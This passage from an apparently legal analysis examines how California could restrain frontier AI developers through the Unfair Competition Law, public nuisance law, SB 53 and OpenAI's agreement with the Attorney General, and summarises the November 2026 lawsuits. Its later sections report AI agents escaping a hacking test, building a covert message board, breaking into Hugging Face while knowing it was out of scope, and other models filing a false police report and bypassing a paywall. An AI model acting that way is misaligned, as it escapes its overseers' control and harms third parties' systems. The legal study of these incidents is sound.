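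In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court also warned judges not to impose their own notions of fairness on business. A judge who enjoined a release that broke no statute and no promise would come close to doing that. The veto of SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases, doesn't make such releases lawful, but it would make a careful judge reluctant to impose the same ban through the unfair prong. The unfair prong is worth including in a complaint, but the state should not rely on it alone.

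### What section 17203 lets a judge order

Section 17203, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), gives courts the power to issue the injunction. It was last amended in November 2004, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17203*. A court may enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. It may make any orders necessary to prevent the practice, including appointing a receiver, an outsider who takes control of property or a business under the court's supervision. It may also order the company to return money it obtained through the practice, such as subscription fees, but it cannot award damages.

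The word "may" gives the judge discretion to refuse an injunction. In *Zhang*, the California Supreme Court explained that the defendant can raise fairness considerations as well as its legal defenses, so the judge could refuse an injunction even if the Attorney General proved every element of the April violation.

The word "necessary" limits what the order can require. In the example, the unlawful act is releasing an above-threshold model without the filter. An order to keep the model off the market until the filter works would prevent that. A permanent ban on selling the model would go further than the violation justifies, because the framework allows the company to sell it with the filter on.

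"Proposes to engage" could be the most useful phrase in the section, because it lets the state sue before a release. Suppose an employee tells the Attorney General that the company has set a launch date and that the filter will not be ready by then. The state could sue immediately, using the launch date, the test results and the unfinished filter as evidence. An internal debate about whether to launch would probably not be enough, since the company would not yet have proposed anything.

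But a suit before the release also gives the company time to change its promise. SB 53 lets the company remove the filter requirement without permission. If it does so before the launch, the planned release no longer violates the framework, and the Attorney General has no violation to borrow for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

Amending the framework to avoid a violation could itself be a violation, because the act also requires the framework to describe how the company revisits and updates it. If the framework promises that the board will approve any weaker safeguard, and an executive rewrites the framework to weaken one without the board's approval, the amendment violates the framework. A developer that promised no such procedure could probably defeat a suit under the unlawful prong by amending its framework. The state would then have to argue that the company had misled customers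 who relied on the old promise, or that the release was unfair.

### Who may sue

Section 17204 lists who may bring a UCL claim. The list includes the Attorney General, district attorneys (the elected county prosecutors), the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people, the San Francisco City Attorney, and some county counsel (the lawyers who represent county governments). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, San Francisco is one of fewer than 10 local governments that can bring these claims, though that count evidently leaves out the district attorneys.

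Public prosecutors sue in the name of the People and do not have to show that they have lost anything. Unlike private plaintiffs, they can also ask for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation under section 17206. If a court counted each paying customer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would exceed SB 53's $1 million at the 401st customer.

Private plaintiffs face a stricter test. Since Proposition 64 passed in 2004, they must have "lost money or property" because of the unfair competition, though the loss can be tiny. In a case about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.," the state's high court let customers sue because they would not have bought the locks, or not at that price, if the label had been accurate. A business that paid for the April model because the framework promised a filter could make the same argument. It could also seek an order protecting the general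 public without bringing a class action, because Proposition 64's class-action rule does not apply to such an order.

A competitor that delayed its own launch to finish a filter might also sue if it could show that it lost customers as a result. It would not have to meet *Cel-Tech*'s antitrust test if it sued under the unlawful or fraudulent prong.

An advocacy group usually buys nothing from the company it objects to, but the California Supreme Court's decision in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* (2023) gives such groups another way to qualify to sue. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of warning doctors in its network who referred patients outside it and threatening to drop those who persisted. The California Medical Association, which has more than 37,000 physician members, believed the policy interfered with medical judgment. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250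 hours investigating the policy, writing a guide for members, dealing with Aetna on their behalf and asking regulators to step in. The association sued under the UCL about two years after it learned of the policy.

Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing, since it would have paid its salaried staff anyway. The lower courts agreed, but the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that staff time has economic value, and that an organization that moves people off one project to deal with a threat to its mission loses the work they would otherwise have done. To qualify, the organization must have a genuine mission that predates the dispute, the company's conduct must threaten that mission, and the organization must have spent the resources on something other than the UCL lawsuit or preparing for it.

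A biosecurity charity founded in 2018 would probably qualify if, when the April model appeared, it took two researchers off a vaccine project to spend a month warning laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. A group formed in May to sue would not qualify, and neither would one whose only expense was hiring an expert to test the model for its complaint. An organization that exists to criticize AI companies falls somewhere in between. It would need to show what its staff would have done if the company had kept its promise, and its case would be weak if they would have criticized a different AI company instead.

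The decision is a limited precedent. The judges held only that the association had enough evidence to go to trial on the point. They also relied on a line of federal cases that the U.S. Supreme Court later narrowed in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), when it refused to let medical groups base a suit on the cost of opposing a drug approval. That ruling does not control how California courts read a California statute. But Proposition 64 borrowed part of its test from federal law, so a developer would ask the state's courts to follow the Supreme Court's ruling.

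### Whether anyone else can borrow SB 53

Even with standing under the UCL, a city attorney or a nonprofit might not be able to base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalty. A court might allow one of them to do so but not the other.

A city attorney has the better case. The restriction covers only SB 53's own penalty, and a city attorney suing under the UCL would ask for the UCL's injunction and penalties. SB 53's override of local rules would not block the suit either, because the city attorney would be enforcing a state statute on behalf of the People of California. The company's most sensible objection is that if a city attorney can borrow SB 53, so can every district attorney, and the company could face dozens of suits over one release, with different judges reading the same framework differently. A judge might suspect that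 the Legislature chose a single enforcer to prevent this, but that alone would probably not persuade a court to extend the restriction beyond the penalty.

A nonprofit's position is less certain. The California Supreme Court's decision in the tobacco case, *Stop Youth Addiction*, favors it, because the plaintiff there was also a private party borrowing a law that only public lawyers could enforce directly. The court's insurance decisions weigh against it. In 1988 the court held that private parties could not sue under a statute listing unfair insurance practices, because the Legislature had meant the Insurance Commissioner to enforce it. The court added in *Zhang* that private parties could not get around this by borrowing the list under the UCL. Justice Kathryn Werdegar objected that the court did not need to decide that in *Zhang*.

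A developer would liken SB 53's phrase "only by the Attorney General" to the insurance statute. The nonprofit would reply that the phrase concerns who collects a penalty, and that SB 53 expressly preserves other remedies. The tobacco case seems more similar, but a trial judge could reasonably rule for either side. Nonprofits brought one of the two San Francisco suits of November 2026, so a judge there may have to consider how far private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law.

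*Zhang* also shows what a private plaintiff can do if borrowing fails. Yanting Zhang sued her insurer over its handling of a fire damage claim on her commercial property. She could not borrow the insurance statute's list of unfair practices, but she also alleged that the insurer had advertised prompt payment with no intention of paying what claims were worth. The court let her UCL claim proceed because false advertising is unlawful independently of that statute. A nonprofit could likewise allege that the developer advertised a filter it never meant to wait for. But private plaintiffs in fraud cases generally have to show that they relied on the false statement, which would be hard for a nonprofit that never trusted the company. Even if the nonprofit won, the court might only order the developer to correct the statement.

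### The suits against "nudify" sites

San Francisco has already used the UCL against AI products in public use. In August 2024, its City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reported that city officials called the suit the first of its kind. The complaint combined the UCL with state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. The city asked the court to order the sites removed, permanently bar the operators from running similar ones, and impose civil penalties.

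The first injunction came on May 30, 2025. That day, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), the San Francisco Superior Court approved a judgment against Briver LLC, which allegedly ran two of the sites. The judgment permanently prohibits the company from operating websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and Briver agreed to pay $100,000. By then, 10 sites were offline or unavailable in California, partly because some of the companies that register internet addresses had voluntarily helped the city take sites down.

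By February 2026 the total had reached 11. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, Briver and Richard Tang. It expected default judgments, which a court enters when a defendant does not respond, against at least three others. It was still trying to serve another, Gaofan Xu.

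These results show that a local prosecutor can use the UCL to get a permanent order against a deployed AI service, with other laws supplying the violations. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen to a frontier developer. Briver agreed to its injunction, so no judge had to decide whether the city was right or whether the order went too far. Several of the other defendants did not appear in court to contest the case. The city accused them of building a business around images that criminal laws prohibit, and a judge would give little weight to the interests of customers of a site that lets users make nude images of children. The April model in the example would have many lawful uses, and its developer would have the money to contest every element of the claim. Even in the nudify case, Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*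 (2025) reported that legal experts warned the litigation might provoke wider First Amendment challenges.

Chiu has approached larger companies more cautiously. In July 2026 he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps in their stores (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). TechSpot counted eight on Apple's App Store and five on Google Play (*San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). The letters, which some coverage described as orders, were demands from a city lawyer, so neither company could be in contempt of court for ignoring one.

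## Could public nuisance law or the Attorney General's other powers support a stop order?

A claim under the UCL's unlawful prong requires a violation of another law, and a developer that promised little in its framework may not have committed one. Suppose a company tests an unreleased model's hacking skills by having agents (copies of the model that act on their own) attack practice computers. The agents escape onto the internet and disable the records systems of three hospitals. The company never promised in its framework to contain its tests, so the Attorney General cannot base a UCL claim on a framework violation. Public nuisance law could still apply, because it depends on the danger to the public and does not require a violation of any other law.

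### What counts as a public nuisance

California's definition of a nuisance, in Civil Code section 3479, dates from 1872. It covers anything "injurious to health", as well as obstructions to the free use of property that interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or neighborhood, or "any considerable number of persons", even if some of them suffer more than others. The remedies under section 3491 are criminal prosecution, a civil action and abatement, which means ending or removing the nuisance. Section 3494 lets any public body or officer with legal authority to do so abate a public nuisance. Against a company, the state would normally file a civil suit and ask the judge to order abatement.

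District attorneys and city attorneys can bring these suits in the name of the People under section 731 of the Code of Civil Procedure. That section does not mention the Attorney General, whose authority comes from older, judge-made law. Private parties can sue only if the nuisance injures them in some special way, which probably includes any one of the three hospitals but does not include a patient who fears the next attack.

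The modern standard comes from the California Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997). Gang members who lived elsewhere had taken over Rocksprings, a four-block neighborhood in San Jose, where they sold drugs, fired guns and threatened residents who complained. The city sued 38 people and won a preliminary injunction of about 24 paragraphs. An appeals court struck out all or part of 15, partly because it thought a judge could forbid only acts that were already crimes. The California Supreme Court reviewed two of those paragraphs and restored both, including one that barred the defendants from standing, sitting, walking or driving with other gang members in public view in Rocksprings, even though doing so is not a crime.

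The court required the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if ordinary people would consider the harm significant. The judge decides whether it is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social usefulness of the activity. In the hospital example, the company would point to the value of its model and of testing it for dangerous skills before release. The state would answer that the judge should weigh the usefulness of testing without adequate containment, which saves the company some time and money but has little other value.

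The court also repeated a 1941 case's rule that judges cannot stretch the statutory definition of a nuisance to cover conduct they merely dislike. In 1930, for example, a court refused to enjoin a loan shark with two criminal convictions because usury did not fit the definition. Disabling hospital records fits much better because it threatens patients' health and stops hospitals from using their property. A claim that powerful AI is bad for society would be closer to the loan shark's case.

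### What the lead paint case required

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017) shows how far abatement can go and what the state must prove to get it. Ten California cities and counties sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in homes. After a trial without a jury, the judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes, educate residents and remove the worst hazards. The Court of Appeal upheld most of the decision. Neltner's *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (2017) reports that by February 2018 the California Supreme Court had declined to hear the companies' appeal.

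The state had to prove that each company knowingly created or helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. The companies argued that paint inside private homes harms only private people. The court answered that housing is a shared community resource and that the public has a right to housing that does not poison children. An Attorney General could make a similar argument about hospitals or the computer networks a city depends on.

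"Knowingly" means actual knowledge. A court can find it if the company *must* have known of the hazard, but not merely because it *should* have known. The court inferred knowledge from a 1910 congressional hearing, a 1914 speech to painters and warnings that a trade association sent its members in the 1930s. The companies did not need to know exactly how lead dust reached children. An AI developer's own records could be much stronger evidence. If its logs showed agents leaving the test environment in May and it ran the same tests again in June, it could hardly deny knowing of the danger, even if its engineers never worked out how the agents escaped.

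The causation standard is favorable to the state. A company's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but even a very minor force can qualify if it had a real effect. In the lead paint case, the state did not have to show whose paint was on which wall. But the appeal court removed homes built after 1950 from the order because the state had not shown that the companies' earlier advertising still led people to use lead paint decades later. A developer could make a similar argument if the state tried to use one model's failures to stop a later model with different safeguards.

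### Whether a risk can be a nuisance before anyone is hurt

Nuisance law sometimes lets the state act before an injury occurs. The *ConAgra* court discussed a 1978 case in which a landowner feared that a city's flood-control decisions would damage its land. The landowner's claim failed because a future nuisance has to be "either probable or imminent", and the landowner offered only speculation. The *ConAgra* court also quoted an older decision that gives judges considerable discretion to decide whether a danger is serious enough to abate.

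These rules are hard to apply to a very small chance of a very large disaster. Suppose credible experts estimate a 1 in 500 chance that a model will help someone kill a million people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, but the disaster is not probable, and nobody can say it is imminent. The state would argue that the seriousness of a danger depends on its size as well as its likelihood. That is a sensible reading of the judge's discretion, but *ConAgra* does not establish it, because the lead paint in that case was already poisoning children every year.

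The lead paint order required replacing windows and doors that had lead paint on them, without proof that each one had harmed a child, because lead paint had already harmed many other children. An AI developer with a record of similar accidents is in a comparable position. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state can prove a pattern like that, a judge does not have to speculate much about whether more accidents will happen. The first use of a model to build a biological weapon is much closer to the landowner's flood, because it has no such history.

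### Whether training counts as well as release

The definition of a nuisance does not require a sale, so activity inside a company can qualify if its effects reach the public. The best precedent is the California mining case *People v. Gold Run* (1884), reproduced by the Instream Flow Council (2022). A mining company washed away hillsides with water and let the debris run into the American River. The debris filled the channel of the Sacramento River downstream, obstructed boats and flooded nearby land. The harm came from the company's mining method rather than the gold it produced, and the court held that this was a public nuisance that the Attorney General could have enjoined.

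Agents that escape from a test and attack hospitals resemble the debris that the mining company in *Gold Run* dumped in the river. Training on well-isolated computers is more like a mine that keeps its debris on its own land. To stop that training, the state would need evidence that something is likely to get out, such as repeated escapes or security too weak to prevent the theft of the model's weights. The state could also cite *Gold Run* against a developer that blames its competitors, because the state could sue one mining company without suing the others that were dumping debris in the same river.

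Nuisance law seems less promising against an ordinary release than against unsafe testing. In *ConAgra*, the companies were liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew that use was dangerous. The court said that making and selling the paint, or failing to warn about it, would not have been enough, and it distinguished an earlier case against gun manufacturers that had not promoted a dangerous use. The company that released its model in April without the promised filter on biological weapons requests knew what the model could do, but it never encouraged anyone to build a weapon, and its terms of use probably prohibited doing so. The state would have to persuade a judge that knowingly switching on an unfiltered service is an affirmative act that creates a hazard, and not just a failure to make a product safer. The company seems to have the stronger argument on that point.

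A judge would also be wary of a claim that reached the whole industry. *Public Nuisance at the Crossroads* (2013), a law review article, describes a 1971 air pollution case against General Motors and other manufacturers, which the court dismissed because the problem was better left to the Legislature. Even a successful claim should produce a limited order. LexPlug's *People v. Mason* summarizes a 1981 dispute over a noisy restaurant, in which the court held that an injunction against a legitimate business may forbid only the acts that cause unreasonable interference. In the hospital example, this suggests an order halting hacking tests until the company can contain them.

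### Whether SB 53 authorizes the conduct

Under Civil Code section 3482, nothing done "under the express authority of a statute" is a nuisance. Even a developer that had followed its framework perfectly would have a weak argument that SB 53 authorized its conduct. Courts require the statute to authorize the very act that causes the harm, either expressly or by the plainest implication. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow frameworks, but it does not license them to release any particular model or run any particular test.

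The paint companies similarly argued that a state law treating deteriorated lead paint as a hazard made intact lead paint lawful. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that a law against some hazards does not authorize the others. It also gave little weight to a failed 2001 bill on lead hazards, which should make a court equally cautious about reading much into the veto of SB 1047.

Compliance could still help the developer in practice. A judge deciding whether a risk is unreasonable may be impressed that the company did everything it promised, particularly if outside experts had approved the safeguards. A framework violation would similarly help the state, but it would not prove a nuisance by itself, because a company can skip a promised test of a harmless model without endangering anyone.

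### The Attorney General's power to sue without a specific statute

The Attorney General can go to court without a statute that mentions AI, or even nuisance. In *D'Amico v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1974), the California Supreme Court said that the Attorney General has broad powers derived from the common law and, "in the absence of any legislative restriction", may file any civil action he or she considers necessary to enforce state law, preserve order or protect public rights.

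The case was about whether California could refuse to license osteopaths as physicians. The court described the Attorney General's powers to explain why the office could make binding concessions on behalf of the medical board, not to decide whether the state could sue a private company. But the passage quotes a 1934 decision, and the California Court of Appeal repeated it in *California Air Resources Bd. v. Hart* (1993), so a developer would struggle to dismiss it as a stray remark.

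This general power lets the Attorney General bring a case, but the state still has to prove that the defendant did something for which the law provides a remedy. The Attorney General would probably lose by arguing only that a model was dangerous and that the public interest required stopping it. The power is useful because it supports a nuisance claim that section 731 does not expressly assign to the office.

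The Legislature can also take the power away. Rain washed minerals from waste piles at the Penn Mine, a copper and zinc mine, into the Mokelumne River and killed salmon and steelhead trout. The Attorney General sued to abate the nuisance. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. New Penn Mines, Inc* (1963), the state lost without a trial because a 1949 law had put a system of regional boards in charge of water pollution. A board had to set requirements and issue a cease and desist order before a district attorney could seek an injunction, and the Attorney General could step in only if the district attorney failed to act. The court concluded that the Legislature would not have built such an elaborate system if the Attorney General could bypass it with a lawsuit.

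The 1949 law's savings clause protected only powers that a state agency was "specifically" permitted or required to use, and the Attorney General's common-law powers were too general to qualify. The Legislature has since written clearer protections into some environmental laws. *Section 12607* (1971) lets the Attorney General seek court orders to protect natural resources, and *Public Resources Code section 40054* preserves the office's power to sue over health hazards, pollution or nuisance without an agency's request. A developer could point out that no such provision exists for AI.

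SB 53 still looks very different from the 1949 law because it has no agency process for a nuisance suit to bypass. SB 53's savings clause also lacks the word "specifically", which was the reason the state lost in *New Penn Mines*. In *Acuna*, the court rejected the gang members' argument that a newer statute on street gangs provided the only way to get a nuisance injunction against them.

That could change if California creates an AI regulator. The mandatory safety standards that the state announced in November 2026 might eventually come with an agency that approves models or orders changes to them. A developer could then cite *New Penn Mines* and argue that the Attorney General must wait for the agency to act. Legislators who want to preserve nuisance suits should say so expressly, as they did in section 40054.

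### OpenAI's agreement with the Attorney General

The state has additional power over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated public purpose) that the nonprofit would still control. California's Attorney General, who supervises charitable assets, could have objected but agreed not to in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the nonprofit's share of the restructured company at about 26 percent, worth $130 billion.

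The agreement contains several commitments on safety:

- The for-profit's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not its stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.
- A contract will give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
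- The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit's board.
- The Attorney General must receive the contract on the approval right, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

So the committee can halt a release, but it is less clear whether it can halt training. Its oversight covers "model development and deployment", and the approval right applies to that work, but the clause on halting mentions only release. The difference matters because, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 largely covers models deployed outside the company. The framework also omits a commitment from OpenAI's older safety policy to stop development at certain critical capability levels. The agreement could therefore reach conduct that SB 53 does not.

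The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no resistance. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and it could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

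### How the state could enforce the agreement

Disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement does not specify a penalty or mention injunctions, so the Attorney General would have to ask for an ordinary contract remedy, such as an order to perform the promise. OpenAI might reply that many clauses are "Representations", which describe how the company will be organized rather than promise anything. However, the words "It is therefore agreed" appear directly above them, which favors the state.

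The state's case would be easiest if the committee ordered a halt and OpenAI released the model anyway. The judge would only have to decide whether OpenAI had to obey its own committee, not whether the model was dangerous. The state would also have a good case if OpenAI reduced the committee's powers without giving notice.

The state is more likely to face a case in which the committee knows of a danger and lets the release go ahead. The agreement authorizes the committee to halt a model but does not require it to do so. The Attorney General would have to show that the directors had considered profits, or had otherwise breached their duties to the nonprofit's mission. Those duties arise under Delaware law, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess directors who considered a question honestly. Evidence that nobody gave the committee the test results would help the state more than evidence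 that the committee made a poor decision.

Delaware's Attorney General reviewed the same restructuring and might also act. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions similar to California's, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California's agreement preserves the state's other claims, so California's Attorney General can sue OpenAI under the UCL and nuisance law without relying on the agreement.

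California seems to have no comparable leverage over Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. No charity controls any of them, so none needed the Attorney General's consent to a restructuring like OpenAI's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit against its public purpose. To get similar commitments from any of these companies, California would probably have to win a lawsuit or negotiate a settlement.

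## What do the San Francisco lawsuits of November 2026 ask the court to do?

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five AI companies from building AI more capable than what they already had. Four days later, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the same court to order OpenAI, one of the five, to change how it tests its models. Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law, and both draw on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Neither suit appears to allege a framework violation. The suits will test whether a California court can restrain a frontier developer, but they may not test whether it can do so to enforce SB 53.

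### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed account in a court filing comes from an earlier case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes the complaint, which relies heavily on OpenAI's own technical report and on one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

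OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased model could hack. According to LASST, it ran the tests without the filters that keep its public models from pursuing dangerous hacking. It also tried to isolate the agents from the internet, with the exception of its internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. The agents turned Artifactory into a covert message board and then used a flaw in it to get out. The dates in the table up to July 11 come from LASST, and the date of OpenAI's announcement comes from *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

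| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May 26 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet through Artifactory |
| June 26 | Agents take administrator control of Artifactory |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the compromised Artifactory offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents soon build a new message board |
| July 10–11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the attack |
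| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| September | The Attorney General announces an investigation and subpoenas OpenAI |
| September 29 | LASST sues OpenAI |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits sue five AI companies |
| November 16 | The Attorney General sues OpenAI |

About 700 agents took part in the attack. They used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets, then uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed more credentials from Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. The California Attorney General says the whole attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

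The 45 days between the first escape and the attack could matter more than the attack itself, because a nuisance claim requires actual knowledge of the hazard. OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on July 5, which shows that it knew something had gone wrong, but not how much it knew. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew of the danger, but if it missed them, it may only have been careless, which is not enough. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous when it chose to test them in a flawed environment, which gives the state a second way to prove knowledge.

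### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

In the first November suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former Attorney General of New Jersey. The fourth paragraph of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* reads, in full, "Defendants must be stopped." The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law.

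The nonprofits are asking the court for two prohibitions, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the 63-page complaint. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most advanced ones as of November 12, 2026. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research aimed at more capable AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the same two bans. Other news reports are less specific. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, says the nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Reuters described an order against further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and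 Claude.

The more specific version is probably the right one, and it is less drastic than the headlines suggest. Under it, a company could keep selling its current models and release a new one if it was cheaper or faster but no more capable, though it could not start work on the next generation.

The complaint challenges five business practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

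- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers; and
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim has the strongest legal basis, because California already has a law against hacking. LASST's suit, which involves two of the same lawyers, uses that law, Penal Code section 502, as its predicate violation. Section 502 applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST also cites Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, which stops a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI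 caused the harm autonomously.

That law alone does not establish LASST's claim. It covers AI alleged to have caused "a harm to the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The law also bans defendants from blaming the AI, but the hacking law still requires them to have acted "knowingly". LASST cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". California courts do not seem to have decided whether a company knows what its agent has written in its reasoning before any employee reads it.

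No comparable California statute prohibits building artificial general intelligence or letting AI do AI research, so to challenge those practices the nonprofits need either the unfair prong of the UCL, which is unsettled, or nuisance law. They seem to be using both. Hetzscholdt describes claims under the unlawful and unfair prongs, and Bot Mutiny notes that the complaint also alleges that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. The Associated Press describes the alleged UCL violation as endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, which is close to the wording of California's nuisance statute.

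This looks like an attempt to borrow nuisance law through the UCL instead of suing under it directly. A nonprofit that has spent staff time on AI risk would struggle to sue directly, because Civil Code section 3493 lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is specially injurious to that person, "but not otherwise". The UCL requires only lost money or property. The companies will probably answer that "but not otherwise" is an express bar of the kind the California Supreme Court has said plaintiffs cannot plead around. The nonprofits can reply that the section restricts nuisance actions and that theirs is a UCL action. Both readings are reasonable, and the court could decide the case on this point without reaching the arguments about AI.

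The hacking claim is the strongest, but it supports only a narrow injunction, such as the one LASST wants, which would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI could obey that order and still train the most powerful model in the world. The court could freeze capabilities only if the claims about superintelligence and self-improvement succeeded, and those have the least legal support.

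### Whether the nonprofits can sue, and what they can prove

The nonprofits base their standing on diversion of resources, a theory the California Supreme Court accepted in the Aetna case. They allege that they had to move resources away from other planned work to deal with the harms threatened by each company's models. The allegation has to cover each company separately because a plaintiff must trace its loss to the defendant it is suing. Hours spent on the Hugging Face attack, for example, would support standing against OpenAI but not against Meta.

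Public Citizen probably has the strongest claim to standing, because it campaigns on drug prices, health care and trade and can point to projects that its staff would otherwise have worked on. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder case to make because responding to AI risk is its ordinary business. According to LASST's complaint, its staff diverted "dozens of hours" and gave three briefings about the attack, while the medical association in the Aetna case estimated 200 to 250 hours. The UCL sets no minimum, though, and the nonprofits' case can probably go ahead if one of the four qualifies.

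The evidence against the five companies is uneven. The incidents at the start of the complaint include OpenAI's agents trying to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and accessing an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. For Google, Meta and SpaceX, the opening paragraphs rely on what their executives or researchers have written or said about the dangers of AI. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) relays a BBC report that Google and Meta have also disclosed similar attacks by their models, so the gap may be narrower for those two. A judge would still have to find grounds for an order against each company separately.

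The complaint cites warnings from Anthropic and from AI executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from one catastrophic AI incident. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

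These statements are fairly strong evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous. They are much weaker evidence that a particular harm is "probable or imminent", the standard for a nuisance that has not happened yet. Amodei's 25 percent covers every way in which AI might go badly, at any company and over no stated period, so a judge cannot use it to determine how likely Anthropic's next model is to hurt anyone. The insurance warning is weaker still, because companies selling shares have every reason to disclose remote risks.

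Hetzscholdt reaches a similar conclusion, finding the evidence of control problems substantial but the case for this injunction "considerably more difficult". One objection is that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can predict with complete certainty how an aircraft or a drug will behave either, but society allows both because it can measure and limit the risks. The objection has some merit, but the nonprofits can reasonably answer that aircraft do not usually act on their own, and that the July attack suggests at least one developer could not limit the risk even inside its own test environment. This answer is stronger against OpenAI's testing practices than against everything that five companies might build.

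Before anyone filed this kind of case, lawyers doubted that a plaintiff could sue to prevent an AI disaster, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported.

### What the state wants from OpenAI

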